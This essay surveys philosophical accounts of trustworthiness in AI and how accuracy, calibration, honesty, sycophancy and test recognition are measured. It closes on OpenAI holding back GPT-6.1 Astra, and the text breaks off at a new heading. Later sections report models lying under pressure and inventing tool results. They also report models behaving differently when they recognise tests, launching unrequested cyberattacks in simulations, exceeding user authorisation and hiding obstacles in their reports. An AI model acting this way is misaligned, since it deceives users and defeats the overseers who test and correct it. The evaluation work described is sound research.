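Andrew Kirton's counterexample concerns an enlisted man whose navy ship had sunk. The officers were relatively safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water. The rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the man seems to have trusted them to break that commitment. They kept it, he nearly drowned, and he felt betrayed. Hawley's defenders could say that the rescuers also had an unspoken commitment to help those in most danger, and that the man trusted them to keep that one. This reply is plausible, but if we can find an unspoken commitment wherever someone feels betrayed, commitments no longer help us predict what people will do or decide when trust is reasonable.

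Jason D'Cruz criticizes Hawley's account of distrust with the example of a financier who buys insurance that pays out when borrowers default. The financier believes the borrowers are committed to repaying but doesn't rely on them to do so. Hawley's account implies that he distrusts them, but he might simply be placing a bet.

Hawley's account requires no particular psychology, so it looks easier to extend to machines. Simion and Kelp consider an extension in which an AI system's design takes the place of its commitments. A program for diagnosing cancer would be "committed" to finding tumours because its designers meant it to find them. They then imagine a program whose faulty design prevents it from recognising the simplest tumours. On this account, it would be as trustworthy as a program that finds them, because it does everything its design requires. For people, Hawley can answer that roles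 bring commitments, so a doctor who never promised to learn about simple tumours still ought to. The same answer for the program would require a design plan for cancer-diagnosing programs in general, but only particular products and types of product have design plans.

Simion and Kelp also object that, on Hawley's account, someone can be trustworthy simply by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that refused every trip would break no commitments, but they deny that it would be trustworthy. This objection seems weaker, because the car, though useless, doesn't let down anyone who knows that it refuses. Similarly, a chatbot that declined all questions about medicines wouldn't help the patient, but she wouldn't end up in hospital from believing it.

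### Being moved by someone's dependence

Jones asks what people need the concept of trustworthiness for, as Craig does with knowledge. We can protect ourselves from a river with canals and embankments, but the river can't take account of the houses we have built beside it. Dogs can adjust their behaviour to what they expect other dogs to do. Human beings can also notice that someone else's plans depend on them, and treat this as a reason to act. In Jones's sense, you count on someone when you build into your plans an expectation of them that will leave you worse off if it is false. She argues that we need a word for people who respond well when others count on them because we want to encourage more people to do so.

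This leads to her definition of basic trustworthiness, on which B is trustworthy for A in a given domain if and only if B is competent in that domain and, if A counted on B there, would take that as a compelling reason to act. The pharmacist is thus trustworthy for the patient about drug interactions if he understands them and would take her counting on him as a compelling reason to get the answer right.

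A compelling reason is one that other reasons don't easily outweigh, though some can. If another customer collapses in the shop, the pharmacist may abandon the patient's question and remain trustworthy, because he has an excuse. He also doesn't have to think about her dependence each time. Most trustworthy behaviour is routine, and he may need to remind himself of her dependence only when he is tempted to skip the check. But he must be able to tell when people are counting on him and for what. If he can't, he will let people down without meaning to, or be officious because he imagines that everyone depends on him. This is one reason it can be hard to be trustworthy towards people from a very different culture.

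Several motives can produce this responsiveness. A friend may take your dependence as a reason out of affection, and a doctor out of conscientiousness. Jones calls such motives "background reason-enabling conditions", meaning facts about a person that explain why something counts as a reason for her. She uses them to explain what the goodwill theories got right. Affection and conscientiousness seemed to make people trustworthy because each can lead a person to respond to someone's dependence.

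Fear can't serve as this motive, she argues. A frightened assistant keeps careful track of what his boss expects because he will suffer if he fails her. If he is sure that she can't punish him on one occasion, he is still afraid of her in general, but the fact that she is counting on him no longer moves him. He had been responding to the prospect of punishment, and her expectations only showed him how to avoid it. Self-interest fails in the same way, as Trifonov's behaviour showed once the profits ended. A conscientious pharmacist, by contrast, is still conscientious after his employer stops reading the log, so he has the same reason to check.

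Jones's test works well for people with a single motive, but most of us have several. Margaret Urban Walker allows trustworthy people to act from "fear of penalties for poor performance". A pharmacist who worries about losing his licence may also care about his patients. Jones can count him as trustworthy if his patients' dependence would still be a compelling reason for him without the penalty. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it would be while the penalty is in force.

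A more serious objection is that Jones's account, like others of its type, makes trustworthiness depend on awareness of being trusted. Baier thinks we often trust people who have no idea that we do. If the patient relies on the factory worker who sealed her box of tablets, he can't respond to her in particular. Jones could say the worker responds to the dependence of whoever takes the tablets, but this stretches an account she built around one person's response to another.

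People may also count on the same person for incompatible things. The commanders of a genocidal army count on a spy to help them, while the resistance counts on him to stop them. He can be trustworthy for one side only by being untrustworthy for the other. Jones concludes that trustworthiness isn't a virtue, since being trustworthy can require letting someone down, whereas being honest never requires a lie. More than one party can also depend on an AI system. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions the NarxCare algorithms, which many American physicians use to score how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. An accurate score serves both the physician and a patient in pain. A score that errs towards suspicion might suit a cautious physician but leave the patient untreated. We therefore need to specify for whom such a system is trustworthy.

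Someone can have basic trustworthiness that nobody discovers. Prejudice may keep others from relying on him, which Jones regards as a form of disrespect, or he may be at fault for giving no sign of what he can do. Jones therefore describes a richer trustworthiness, which adds the ability to signal reliably what one can be counted on for. Craig also required a good informant to be recognisable, but Jones gives the informant some responsibility for making himself so.

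Saying "trust me" achieves little here, as Baier pointed out, because people who don't already trust the speaker will want a reason to. Signals consist mainly of behaviour that anticipates what people need. A pharmacist who asks about a patient's other medicines before she mentions them shows her something about how he works. He must also know the limits of his own competence, or he will advertise skills he lacks and hide some that he has. Friends can correct his view of himself, and a licensing board can check his competence and announce it. People may rely on false signals for a long time. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications.

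### The case that AI systems can only be reliable

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that worked on the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the argument behind such charges in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. According to this argument, a party is trustworthy only if it has the right motivations, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motivations, goodwill or moral obligations, so they cannot be trustworthy.

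Critics who argue this way mean that a program without a will would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, unlike a malicious pharmacist, who is untrustworthy. By their argument, someone who warns a patient that a chatbot is untrustworthy about medicines makes the same mistake as someone who recommends it as trustworthy, and ought to call it "unreliable" instead.

Gambetta and Hawley would reject the first premise, because neither requires a particular motive. Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives the critics a reason to insist on one. He builds on Jones and on Thomas Simpson, who also asks what purpose the concept of trust serves. Al argues that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome their vulnerabilities, and that the trusted party's ability to respond to trust matters for this. Opponents point out that we also trust animals and institutions, which aren't human.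 Al replies that these could respond to trust, whereas narrow AI systems cannot. He concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and be held responsible.

This is convincing for a program that only classifies scans, which gives the same result for the same image whether a surgeon is about to operate or a technician is testing the software. Chatbots are a less clear case. If the patient writes that she has already had one stroke and will take both tablets tonight relying on the chatbot's answer, the chatbot may become more cautious and urge her to ring a pharmacist. Such a system can at least detect that someone is counting on it, and "narrow" no longer obviously describes it.

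The chatbot might still be tracking something that merely accompanies her dependence, as the frightened assistant did. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a cautious reply could reflect what raters tend to approve of. Jones's method suggests looking at conversations in which the patient plainly hopes to hear yes but a yes would harm her. A system that tracked approval would tend to reassure her, while one that tracked her dependence would warn her. Even if a system warned her consistently, a critic could object that programs don't deliberate, and Jones requires the trusted party to give someone's dependence a justifying role in its practical deliberation. But Jones's remarks about routine weaken this objection a little, since she doesn't expect trustworthy people to reason explicitly each time.

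A language model would be a harder case for the critics if its developer had trained it to act on the same values in every conversation, including care for people who depend on its answers. Zanotti and colleagues grant that there may be no reason in principle why AI systems could not one day have intentions and free will, but they call such systems a conjecture and assume that present ones lack motivations. Critics would have to argue for that assumption in the case of this model. They could say that its "values" are only tendencies to produce certain text. Their opponents could answer that a person's values are also seen in steady tendencies in what she says and does. Durán and Pozzi list several accounts on which AI systems have a minimal form of agency or intentionality and can bear normative commitments. Supporters of these accounts would presumably welcome the model as an example.

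Whether the model's values were stable would be a separate question. Trifonov looked dependable for as long as the officer had something to offer him. Likewise, a model might have learned to act on its values only in the kinds of conversation that its developers rated. If it had learned to care, in all its conversations, that people were depending on it, it would come close to meeting Jones's condition. Having acquired that care through training by software engineers wouldn't by itself disqualify the model, because parents and teachers deliberately foster the same responsiveness in children.

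### Trustworthiness as doing what a thing is for

Simion and Kelp want an account of trustworthiness that would still hold if AI systems turned out to have no psychology. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a thing if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it, and less trustworthy the weaker that disposition is. When people simply call her trustworthy, context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition must be. For example, a physician's patients may have different tasks in mind from her hospital's managers.

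On this account, a machine can have obligations because it has functions. The function of a heart is to pump blood. Pumping kept our ancestors alive, which helps to explain why there are still hearts, and a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. Simion and Kelp call a function with this sort of history "etiological". Artefacts also have design functions, which come from their makers' intentions and don't depend on success, so a failed invention still has one. Cutting is normally both the design function and the etiological function of a kitchen knife. Where the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. A cancer program whose design makes it miss simple tumours therefore fails in its obligations, however well it follows that design, because finding tumours is why such programs continue to exist. The appeal to design commitments could not give this verdict.

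Simion and Kelp also use functions to explain official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. The European expert group's assessment list has seven requirements, including transparency and accountability. Simion and Kelp complain that such lists don't explain why an item belongs on them. On their account, whether a requirement applies to a system depends on what the system is for. A credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, since people who have been refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. They think a diagnostic system doesn't need to explain much to patients, who would understand little of it. That conclusion seems hasty, because a patient who has to choose between treatments can use even a partial explanation, and her doctor can use a fuller one.

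Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, defends Simion and Kelp against the objection that obligations are as distinctively human as goodwill. He argues that attributing obligations to an AI system is no more objectionable than saying that a heart should pump blood. His own objection concerns how many AI systems the account can cover. A cancer program survives because it represents the world accurately, but many other systems survive for other reasons. AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, succeeds by writing code that solves practical problems. ChatGPT, as Carter described it in early 2023, aimed at fluent conversation, even when this made it less accurate. YouTube's recommendation system exists to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue.

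Carter presents Simion and Kelp with a dilemma. If all these functions create the relevant obligations, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it does everything it can to keep people watching. Yet researchers have found that it disproportionately recommends conspiracy videos, and Carter treats it as clearly untrustworthy. If only the function of representing the world accurately creates those obligations, the recommender rightly doesn't count as trustworthy, but neither do AlphaCode and most of the AI systems that people are now building.

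Simion and Kelp could point out that an etiological function arises from a benefit, and distinguish the two cases by who receives it. Working code benefits programmers, while the hours that viewers spend on conspiracy videos chiefly benefit the company. Simion and Kelp could therefore require that the benefit go to the person who trusts the system. This would also bring their account closer to Jones's, in which trustworthiness is always trustworthiness for someone.

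However, many viewers enjoy conspiracy videos, and many people enjoy having a chatbot agree with them. If users keep returning to a chatbot because it tells them what they want to hear, its agreeableness helps explain why it continues to exist. Its function would then include telling the patient that her tablets are safe, even when they aren't. To avoid this result, Simion and Kelp would need a standard of benefit that doesn't simply follow from what keeps a product in use. Their account shows how a machine without motives can fall short of a norm, but it is less successful at showing that the norms that apply to the machine are the ones its users need.

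### Changing the concept, or settling for reliability

Zanotti and colleagues propose keeping the phrase "trustworthy AI" but separating it from trust between people. The two notions would share a core, but the one for AI would cover the ethics of how people design and use a system as well as its performance. The patient could then call a chatbot untrustworthy, though not unreliable, if it answered her questions about medicines accurately while the company passed those questions on to an advertiser. The risk is that people will keep using one word for both notions and will expect the same concern from the chatbot as from a pharmacist.

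Durán and Pozzi divide the philosophical debate using the usual formula, in which trust is reliance plus an extra factor. They describe two competing accounts of when reliance is justified. Supporters of transparency want to reveal how an algorithm works, so that people can understand it and form beliefs about its output. Supporters of "computational reliabilism" accept that its workings may stay hidden and look instead for indicators of reliability, such as technical robustness and a good fit with established scientific practice. The second approach is closer to how the patient judges her pharmacist, since she can't inspect his reasoning either.

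Philosophers who apply trust to AI also disagree about the extra factor. For Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, it is the absence of monitoring. A physician who starts using a medical AI system keeps revising her beliefs about its performance, and she trusts it once she stops revising them and simply relies on it. On this account, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system, because they relied on it without checking it, but the account leaves open whether the system deserved that trust. For Philip Nickel, trusting an AI system means giving it discretion. People expect the system to meet certain norms, and its designers are responsible for whether it does. Margit Sutrop holds that what looks like trust in AI is really trust in the people who design and develop it.

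Mark Ryan would drop the word "trust" and speak only of reliance on AI. The patient could still have more to go on than a record of past accuracy, because a system can report how likely each answer is to be right. An answer of "safe" with a 99% chance of being right calls for a different decision about the tablets than one with a 60% chance. A system that reported these chances well would have the signalling ability that Jones adds in her richer notion of trustworthiness, without the motive that she requires in the basic one. For many purposes that may be enough. But the stated chances are useful only if they match the results, and someone has to check this on questions whose answers are known. A system that passed could still mislead the patient on kinds of questions that the check didn't include.

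### Betrayal, responsibility and untested situations

Holton thinks that to trust people is to treat them as responsible for what they do and to be ready to feel betrayed by them. On Simion and Kelp's account, a chatbot can be untrustworthy, but that doesn't make it appropriate to resent the chatbot, just as a heart's failing doesn't make it appropriate to resent the heart. On Jones's account, only a system that could treat the patient's dependence as a reason could betray her. If no chatbot can do this, her sense of betrayal should be directed at people, or at an institution that can respond to her. On Hawley's account, a company that advertises its chatbot for health questions has arguably taken on a commitment, and the patient can hold the company to it.

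It also matters who is responsible for a failure. Nickel and Sutrop disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system itself, but both leave its designers responsible. Pepijn Al thinks people should place their trust where they can also place responsibility. If a chatbot met Jones's conditions, they would give its developer little support for blaming the chatbot for a harmful answer. A pharmacist can be trustworthy while his employer is still liable for how the shop trains and supervises him. Unlike the pharmacist, a chatbot can't compensate the patient or lose a licence.

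Knowing an informant's motive helps most with prediction when there is no relevant record. Suppose the patient mentions that she will be driving all night, which none of the pharmacist's earlier customers had done. If he is motivated by her dependence on him, he will probably warn her about drowsiness, although she asked only whether the tablets were safe together. A colleague who worries only about the log may answer just the question it records. We can predict this because we have long experience of both caring and frightened people, and know roughly what each will do.

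We have much less experience of this kind with AI systems. A model that acts on good values in every test may still apply them strangely in a situation its developers never tried. But a system with no values at all might warn the patient about driving because similar warnings were common in its training data. Knowing that a system has the function of keeping patients safe helps little here, since a function determines what the system ought to do in an unfamiliar case, not what it will do. Whichever account of trustworthiness is right, predicting an AI system's behaviour will require evidence from situations unlike the ones it was trained on.

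## Which properties make an AI system a good source, and how they are tested

A patient who asks a chatbot about her tablets needs it to be right about drug interactions and to say when it is unsure. She also needs its best answer regardless of what she hopes to hear or how she words the question. These needs correspond to four properties: accuracy, confidence calibration, honesty and steadiness. Developers and outside researchers test them separately because a system can have one without another. Many of the results appear in system cards, the documents developers publish about new models.

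### Accuracy

To measure accuracy, testers ask a system questions they know the answers to and count how many it gets right. The score depends heavily on which questions they choose. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, but 60.1% on a set called 100Q-Hard, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 46% and 41% on the same two sets.

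OpenAI's figures for its model GPT-5.2 Thinking look far better, partly because OpenAI used thousands of prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations and counted each claim separately. Aigazine reports that only 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A response usually makes several claims, and if it made seven independent ones, each with a 0.8% chance of error, it would have about a 5.5% chance of containing a mistake. A patient acts on the whole answer, so the rate per response matters more to her. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 1.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5 Thinking.

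An average over all kinds of conversation is a poor guide to how reliable a model is on drug interactions, where the ten models in *DrugRAG* differed widely. Developers test some domains separately. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has one section on hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and another on health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's later flagship, includes a hallucination test on cases that users had flagged. These cases come from real use, but users can flag only the errors they notice.

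Graders also make mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that compares answers with a fixed list will reject a correct answer if the list lacks that wording. It also separates errors about the world from errors about the material a user supplies. If the patient pastes in the leaflet from her cold remedy and the chatbot misstates the part about blood pressure, a test of general medical knowledge would not have revealed that weakness.

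Some errors are hard to avoid because the facts follow no pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors with a mathematical argument about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Intuitively, a text with many facts that appear only once probably leaves out many others, and nobody can work out a missing birthday from the rest. Drug interactions are more regular than birthdays, since similar drugs often interact in similar ways, but a rare interaction with an unusual cause may be harder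 to infer.

### Confidence calibration

Suppose a system gives each answer a percentage chance of being right. Its confidence is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, about 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group they take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Then they average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

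expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right in the group − average confidence in the group|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, or 75%, so its confidence and accuracy differ by 0.15. It gets 24 of the second group right, or 60%, so the difference is zero. The expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated chatbot, is the average of these differences weighted by each group's share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

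Suppose a second chatbot gives the same 100 answers but says "69%" every time. Since 69 of the answers are right, its calibration error is zero, but the percentage doesn't help the patient tell which answers are more likely to be right. The first chatbot has worse calibration but some discrimination, because its 90% answers are right more often than its 60% answers. A patient who knew how often its 90% answers were right could correct for the error by reading "90%" as 75%.

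One way to measure discrimination is to calculate how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The second chatbot scores 50%, no better than chance, and the first scores about 58%, only slightly better. Good calibration and good discrimination are both desirable, and a low calibration error doesn't show that a system discriminates well.

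The calibration error also depends on how testers group the answers. Suppose a system gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 50%, and gets 35 of each 50 right. With two groups, the error is 0.2. If testers put all 100 answers in one group, the average confidence and the share right are both 70%, so the error is 0. Similarly, a chatbot that is overconfident about medicines and too hesitant about history could look well calibrated on a test that mixes the two subjects.

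Language models carry some usable information about their own chances of being right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers took the probabilities that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, assigned to its answers, rescaled them, and sorted the answers into narrow bands of confidence. The error rate fell steadily as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97. This is strong evidence that confidence ordered the bands correctly, but weaker evidence of calibration, since a system that overstated its chances by 20 points throughout could produce the same correlation. The patient also sees the chatbot's words rather than these probabilities, and the researchers treat a model's stated confidence as a second measure, partly independent of the first.

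### Why guessing pays on most tests

Ideally, a chatbot that is very unsure about the patient's tablets would say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's scoring methods discourage this. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For the same reason, a student should never leave a question blank in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

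Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets about 8 right and scores about 68. The second will place higher in a published ranking, although it has also made about 32 false statements. Developers who train or select models for high scores will tend to prefer it.

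A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns nothing, a model with probability p of being right can expect p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering, which is above zero only when p is above 75%. The guesser in the example would score about −28, while the more cautious model would still have 60. A penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above a threshold t, so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9.

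Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it below a reasonable-looking answer that contains hallucinations. They would rather change these benchmarks than add new hallucination tests, because a few new tests would have little influence next to the established ones. They would also state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, as some human exams state their penalties. Testers could then compare a model's answers at several thresholds. A model has what Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration" if it says "I don't know" exactly when its chance of being right falls below the stated threshold, even if it never gives a percentage.

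This is a convincing account of what the scoring rewards, but it leaves open how much of the guessing the scoring has caused. GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident, even though the researchers gave it no threshold, so it had apparently kept some tendency to hold back when unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

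A single penalty also treats all errors alike, even though some could harm the patient more than others. A wrong warning may leave her with a blocked nose for a few days, but wrong reassurance may put her in hospital. A test of medical advice could penalize wrong reassurance more heavily. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but think it impractical to work out that harm for every problem and group of users. Testers would also have to check that a model still answers enough questions, because one that always abstains never makes an error.

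### Honesty as distinct from accuracy

A chatbot might answer a neutral question about the patient's tablets correctly but give a false answer when somebody has asked it to promote the cold remedy. More medical knowledge wouldn't prevent this. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers often present tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, which makes models appear more honest simply because they know more.

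Ren and colleagues' own test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. It uses 1,500 examples written and checked by people, each built around a factual question, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by having it draft publicity for a client. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and in some cases they ask two further questions to check whether related answers are consistent. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief, and they count a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief as a lie. They score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

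Suppose the patient's chatbot has learned from a mistaken leaflet that her tablets are safe to take together, and it says so in every situation. On this test it is inaccurate but honest. It would be accurate but dishonest if it said the combination was dangerous when asked a neutral question, but told an online pharmacy's customers that it was safe.

The 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested often lied. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that differences in honesty probably come from how developers design and fine-tune their models. A correlation across models from different companies can't show that extra computing itself made any of them less honest, but the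 larger models' greater knowledge had not made them honest.

The test needs only stable answers from a language model, so it doesn't have to settle whether the model has beliefs to contradict. If the model's neutral answers disagree with each other, it is recorded as having "no belief" and the test doesn't count a lie. A more practical objection is that some of the prompts ask the model to help someone else deceive an audience. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of prompt, including requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to generate disinformation. A model that writes a misleading press statement when told to might still answer the patient truthfully. Other prompts are closer to her situation. In one kind, the model's hidden instructions contain the true facts and encourage it to tell the user something else, as an online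 pharmacy's instructions might if the pharmacy wanted to conceal a side effect.

The scoring has limits too. A second language model decides what each answer claims, and on 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, their results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its reports matched the test's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. Both results give the method reasonable support, but it can still be wrong in individual cases.

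The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so evasive answers raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but none of the leading models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Claude Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 95.4% on MASK, the same as the best earlier Claude models. If Anthropic scored the test in the original way, some of the responses counted as honest may have been evasions. Two-thirds of the examples have also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on them, though Ren and colleagues keep 500 back to detect this. Even so, the rise from 73.4% to 95.4% probably reflects a real improvement in how Claude models respond to this kind of pressure.

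MASK counts false statements but not omissions, so it would miss a true but misleading remark such as "plenty of people take those two together". Omissions matter particularly when a system works on someone's behalf. If a chatbot couldn't open the interactions database and answered from memory, the patient needs to know that. *Honesty & Hallucinations* notes that earlier Claude models often invented the output of tools they couldn't use, whereas Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

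A new model can also improve on some measures of honesty and get worse on others. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviews OpenAI's tests of that model on prompts like those its users send. The model gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often than its predecessor, but it invented tool results and presented partial answers as complete much less often. OpenAI suspected that its tests had wrongly flagged some of the responses. Mowshowitz replies that a developer without time to investigate such flaws should assume the worst. For the patient, the invented tool results are probably the worse fault, because she cannot see that the database check never happened.

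### Steadiness and sycophancy

A system is steady if its answers depend on the facts of the case, such as the dose or a history of stroke, and not on who is asking, how they phrase the question or whether somebody is testing the system. Even an honest and accurate answer is of limited use if another patient with the same tablets would get a different one.

The simplest check is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, which shows that it was guessing. It also answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", although the answer is 1. Researchers use this kind of disagreement to detect hallucinations. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is true, because a model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it every time.

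Sycophancy is a failure of steadiness in which the answer follows what the user seems to want. Researchers can test for it by keeping the facts the same and changing the user's apparent opinion. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) shows that Anthropic reports more than one "honesty rate". One is the MASK score, and another comes from a false-premise test, which measures whether a model will tell users that they are mistaken. For example, the patient might ask, "Since these two are safe together, which should I take first?", and a sycophantic chatbot would tell her the order instead of correcting her.

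*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview passed the false-premise test 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model still failed about one time in five, even though it scored 95.4% on MASK. Some failures may come from ignorance, because a model can't correct an error it can't detect. To isolate sycophancy, testers would need to also ask the same question neutrally and count only the failures where the model answered the neutral version correctly.

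Such a test should also include true premises. A chatbot that contradicted everybody would correct every false belief but be as uninformative as the pharmacist who says yes to everyone. If a chatbot accepted 95% of true premises and 20% of false ones, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 4.75, about the same as a warning from the source described earlier. Developers may find it hard to make a chatbot less agreeable without making it too negative, or the reverse. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

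Comparisons between companies need more caution. In Anthropic's data, Claude Opus 4.7 scores much better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 on tests for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. But Anthropic chose the tests and sells one of the three models, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison with earlier Claude models is somewhat more reliable, since Anthropic has less reason to make its older models look bad, though it still wants each new model to look like an improvement.

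### When a system can recognise a test

A test of an AI system can mislead testers if the system recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. In the same way, a pharmacist who checks for drug interactions only when an inspector is in the shop will pass every inspection. Suppose a chatbot wrongly reassures 20% of hopeful patients in real use, but recognises 90% of test conversations and answers all of those carefully. Testers would find a failure rate of only 2%.

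Developers look for signs that their models can recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Such remarks are an imperfect measure, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes two measures that gave conflicting results on whether that model's awareness of tests had risen. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model would behave worse elsewhere, but it makes good results weaker evidence of how the model will treat a real patient. Bad results remain about as worrying as before.

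Test designers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which might give a prompt away. Designers can also base tests on real work. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its programming tool, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK government's AI Security Institute found nearly the reverse in its own simulations. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra launched unrequested cyberattacks significantly more often than Sol did.

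Both results could be correct, because the first concerns the kind of programming OpenAI's employees ask for and the second comes from simulations that gave the model an opportunity to attack. The first result is more relevant to a user with routine work, and the second to someone about to give the model wide access to a network.

Even a long run of good results leaves some risk. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. That calculation assumes the tests resemble real use. In a later revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh it alongside the remaining failures and the evidence that the model recognises tests.

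### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing complex tasks and showed less "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to the CBS News article *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

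Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, and was less reliable when explaining what it had done. So it had become more competent but worse in two respects that affect whether users should trust it. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets an obstacle. Persistence helps a model finish difficult jobs, but it can also lead the model to break a restriction that its user meant it to respect.

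Jain's statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. OpenAI had some reason to present the decision as a sign of its high standards. But it also gave up a planned release, which makes its admission more credible than a claim that the model was safe would have been. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

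OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system acts as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the omission of obstacles in a section called "Blocker Deception". A chatbot with this fault might give a patient a fluent summary of her medicines without mentioning that it had failed to open one of the leaflets.

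## Whether trust is an emotion

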